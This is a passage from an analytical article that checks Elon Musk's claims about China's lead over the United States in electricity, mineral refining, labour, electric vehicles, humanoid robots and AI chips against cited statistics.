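He is right about the direction. China's electricity output grew by 484 TWh in 2025, four times America's increase, and solar supplied more than two-thirds of that growth. But solar supplied only 11% of China's electricity that year, while thermal plants, mostly coal, supplied 60%. These figures contradict Fortune (2026), which described China as relying mainly on solar power when it reported Musk's remarks at Davos in January.

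### From electricity to economic strength

Musk called electricity "a good proxy for the real economy" and said that three times the electricity would mean roughly three times the industrial capacity. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the measure. Its GDP figures are IMF projections for 2025, collected by Statistics Times. Its investment figures are for 2024 and come from ITIF (2026), an American think tank. Figures marked "purchasing power" are adjusted for China's lower prices.

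| Measure | China as a multiple of the United States |
|---|---|
| Steel output | 12 |
| Electricity used by industry | about 6 |
| Electricity output | 2.4 |
| Investment in productive capital, at purchasing power | 2.3 |
| Manufacturing output in dollars | about 1.6 |
| GDP at purchasing power | 1.3 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 0.6 |

Electricity use overstates the size of China's economy because so much of it goes to industry. 周 (2026), in *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%*, puts industry and construction at 63.6% of China's electricity use, compared with about a quarter for industry in the United States. Aluminium is an extreme case. In 2025 China used around 600 TWh to make 45 million tons of it, worth about $120 billion. Nvidia earns more than $200 billion a year and uses very little electricity, though the factories in Taiwan that make its chips use a lot.

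Electricity use can also grow without industry growing. In October, China's four most energy-intensive industries used 0.8% less electricity than a year earlier, while vehicle charging accounted for half of the country's total increase.

The best case for Musk's focus on heavy industry is that GDP includes output that doesn't help in a war or a blockade. Health care makes up nearly a fifth of US GDP, but that spending can't be converted into shipbuilding capacity. China builds more than half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, and the United States builds around 0.1%. China also made 833 GW of solar cells in 2025. At that rate, it makes the 100 GW that Musk wants from SpaceX and Tesla in about six weeks. A country that already has factories, engineers and suppliers can switch to new products much faster than one starting from nothing.

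### Ore, gallium and rare earths

Musk said that China refines about twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined, or about two-thirds of the total. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, gives China's share for six important materials: 94% for battery-grade graphite, 84% for the rare earths used in magnets, 76% for cobalt, 74% for lithium, 47% for copper and 31% for nickel. The simple average is 68%, close to Musk's figure. The nickel share understates China's control, since Chinese-owned firms also run about three-quarters of Indonesia's nickel refining.

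Musk's claim is less accurate by weight. China makes about 60% of the world's aluminium and just over half of its steel. But a shortage of a rare metal can stop a production line as easily as a shortage of steel, so the average is a reasonable way to judge dependence.

His figure of 98% for gallium is correct, or slightly low. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts China's share of primary production at 99%. The market is small. According to the same summary, the United States used about 19 tons in 2025, and its imports of the metal cost around $15 million.

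China has already used this power. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earths, and some carmakers outside China had to cut or stop production. It announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them for a year. The International Energy Agency estimates that fully enforcing the October controls could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate suspension of restrictions on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States now runs to 27 January 2027.

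Musk told Collison that America needs Optimus to build refineries because "you just run out of humans". The IEA points instead to higher costs. Refineries outside the dominant country cost 20% to more than 150% more to build, because equipment and construction are more expensive, and about 50% more to run, mainly because of raw materials and energy. Skills, permits and a lack of equipment suppliers are also problems. Robots might make construction cheaper, but they wouldn't lower the price of ore or speed up permits. Tesla built a lithium refinery in Texas without Optimus and planned for fewer than 200 permanent jobs there.

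Government money has had some effect. The US Department of Defense guaranteed the mining company MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals. MP has also stopped sending its ore to China, so Musk's story of American ore being shipped there and returning as magnets was out of date. China's share of refining for magnet metals fell from above 90% to 84% last year.

### Population and productivity

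China has 1.405 billion people, 4.1 times as many as the United States, so Musk's "four times" is right. He is also right that American fertility fell below replacement level in the early 1970s. He used this to argue that America "can't win on the human front", but China's birth rate is far lower, at 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025, compared with between 10 and 11 in the United States. China had 7.9 million births and 11.3 million deaths, while the United States had about half a million more births than deaths. China now has only 2.2 times as many babies as the United States, so its advantage in young workers will shrink by almost half in a generation. That will be too late to matter if robots take over the work in the next ten years.

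Musk's claim about hard work has some support, since employees of Chinese companies work about 49 hours a week on average, around ten more than Americans. His suggestion that China may also be ahead in productivity per person is wrong for the economy as a whole. Output per worker in 2025 was 184,413 yuan in China, or about $25,800, and about $187,000 in the United States, seven times as much. Adjusting for purchasing power reduces the gap to 3.3 times, but measuring output per hour instead of per worker would widen it again.

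He may have been thinking of particular factories, such as Tesla's Shanghai plant, which made about half of the company's cars in 2025. China's output per worker rose 6.1% that year, and ITIF (2025) finds that its productivity has grown faster than America's in almost every recent year. *Q1 2026* (Fleming, 2026) puts American manufacturing productivity 3% below its 2011 peak. But even if productivity kept growing at 6.1% a year in China and at 2.9% in the United States, the American rate in the year to early 2026, China would need nearly 40 years to catch up.

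Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the idea that America lacks people, saying it has enough workers for every relevant purpose and that many foreigners would love to come and take these jobs. He also points to China's low fertility and high youth unemployment. At the end of 2025, about one in six non-students aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities was looking for work, so China has more young workers than jobs for them.

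His argument is strong on economics. American factories employ about 13 million people, so moving just 1% of the country's workers into manufacturing would enlarge the factory workforce by an eighth. His argument is weaker on politics, because net immigration to the United States roughly halved in the year to mid-2025. Musk can also reply that no plausible amount of immigration would close a gap of a billion people. But that gap matters only if America has to make everything itself, and it can buy from Japan, South Korea, Mexico and Europe.

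### Electric vehicles

Patel said that BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, was "reaching" Tesla's sales, but BYD had already outsold Tesla in 2025, with 2.26 million fully electric cars to Tesla's 1.64 million. BYD also sold about as many plug-in hybrids as fully electric cars. China made 16.5 million electric and plug-in vehicles that year, 25% more than in 2024. Axios' *Newsom calls Musk "one of the great disappointments" of this era* (2026) puts China's share of the world market at 70%.

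The "massive flood of Chinese vehicles" that Musk predicted has also begun. China exported about 7 million vehicles in 2025, including 2.6 million electric and plug-in ones. The United States keeps them out with a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. Tariffs can protect Tesla there, but most of the world's car buyers live in other countries. The European Union adds duties of up to 35% to its normal 10%, but BYD pays only 17% extra and still sells there.

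Dominating this market doesn't necessarily bring large profits. Chinese factories ran at 74% of capacity in 2025 and factory prices fell 2.6%, partly because so many companies were making the same things. Still, this is the sector where Musk's claim looks most accurate, and a breakthrough in robotics may not be the obvious remedy. Axios reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Musk of surrendering the market to China by turning Tesla towards robots, and also blamed President Trump for ending support for electric cars.

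### Humanoid robots

Chinese companies also ship the most humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. The Chinese firms AgiBot and Unitree shipped around 70% of them, and Tesla shipped about 150. At 500 a week, Tesla would now make about 26,000 a year, but Chinese output is growing too. Unitree alone was aiming for up to 20,000 in 2026.

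Patel asked how Unitree could sell humanoids for $6,000 or $13,000. Musk answered that Optimus is larger, stronger and more intelligent, which is a fair distinction. Unitree's $13,500 G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and can lift only two or three kilograms with each arm. Most buyers have been universities, laboratories and companies that put on shows, not factories. UBTech, which sells to factories, said in January that its humanoids were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality.

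China is therefore ahead in making humanoids, but neither China nor Tesla has shown that its humanoids can do much useful work. China's cheap robots may still help it keep its lead, because thousands of researchers are learning to program them and suppliers are getting practice at making motors, gears and sensors.

### AI models and chips

AI is the weakest part of Musk's claim. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, which puts China close behind but not in a dominant position.

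According to investingLive, Musk told the Moonshots podcast in January that China would have more AI computing power than any other country because of its electricity. Figures for 2026 suggest that electricity isn't what limits China's AI computing power. Chinese internet data services used 89 TWh in the first ten months of the year, 41% more than a year earlier but only 1% of the country's electricity. That is an average of 12 GW for all such services, not just AI. American data centres used over 4% of US electricity in 2023. The United States has 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022, so China can have at most two-fifths as much of that computing power as the United States.

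China lacks advanced chips, partly because it can't buy ASML's best chip-printing machines. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Cheap electricity partly makes up for worse chips, but not for having too few of them. Huawei's largest system in 2025 delivered 1.7 times the computing power of a comparable Nvidia rack but used nearly four times the electricity.

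These figures support Collison's view that American export controls have been effective. When he asked whether there should be more of them, Musk replied by praising Chinese manufacturing. The United States had already loosened one important control in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Such sales ease China's most serious shortage, which is of advanced chips. Supporters argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and take customers away from Huawei.

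Musk expects China to have "pretty compelling chips" by about 2029 or 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine like ASML's. The prototype hadn't made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. Musk's forecast is therefore plausible, but it looks early for large-scale production.

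### Who would close the loop first

Patel saw Musk's plan as circular, because America needs robots to match China's manufacturing but needs manufacturing to build the robots. He argued that if skilled workers and factories determine who can build the most humanoids, China will have humanoids first and use them to build more. Musk answered, "Well, we'll see. Maybe," then said Tesla could quickly get a small number of robots building more robots.

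China starts well ahead. Its factories made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, 28% more than the year before. In 2024 they installed 295,000, compared with 34,000 in the United States. Tesla also needs Chinese suppliers to start building Optimus, the robot that is supposed to free America from Chinese supply chains. Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an earlier Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. In April 2025 Musk told investors that China's restrictions on magnets had affected Optimus production.

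Musk's best answer is that the quality of robots matters more than their number at this stage. A million robots that can dance but can't assemble a motor can't build more robots. If American companies develop good enough robot hands and AI first, even a few thousand capable robots could start growth that China couldn't match with worse ones.

But their lead would have to be long enough to offset China's greater manufacturing capacity. If the number of capable robots doubled every six months, a seven-month lead, which is what America has in AI, would give it 2.2 times as many robots as China. China installs 8.6 times as many industrial robots a year as America. If the same ratio applied to the humanoids each could build with the same technology, America would need a lead of about 19 months to stay ahead.
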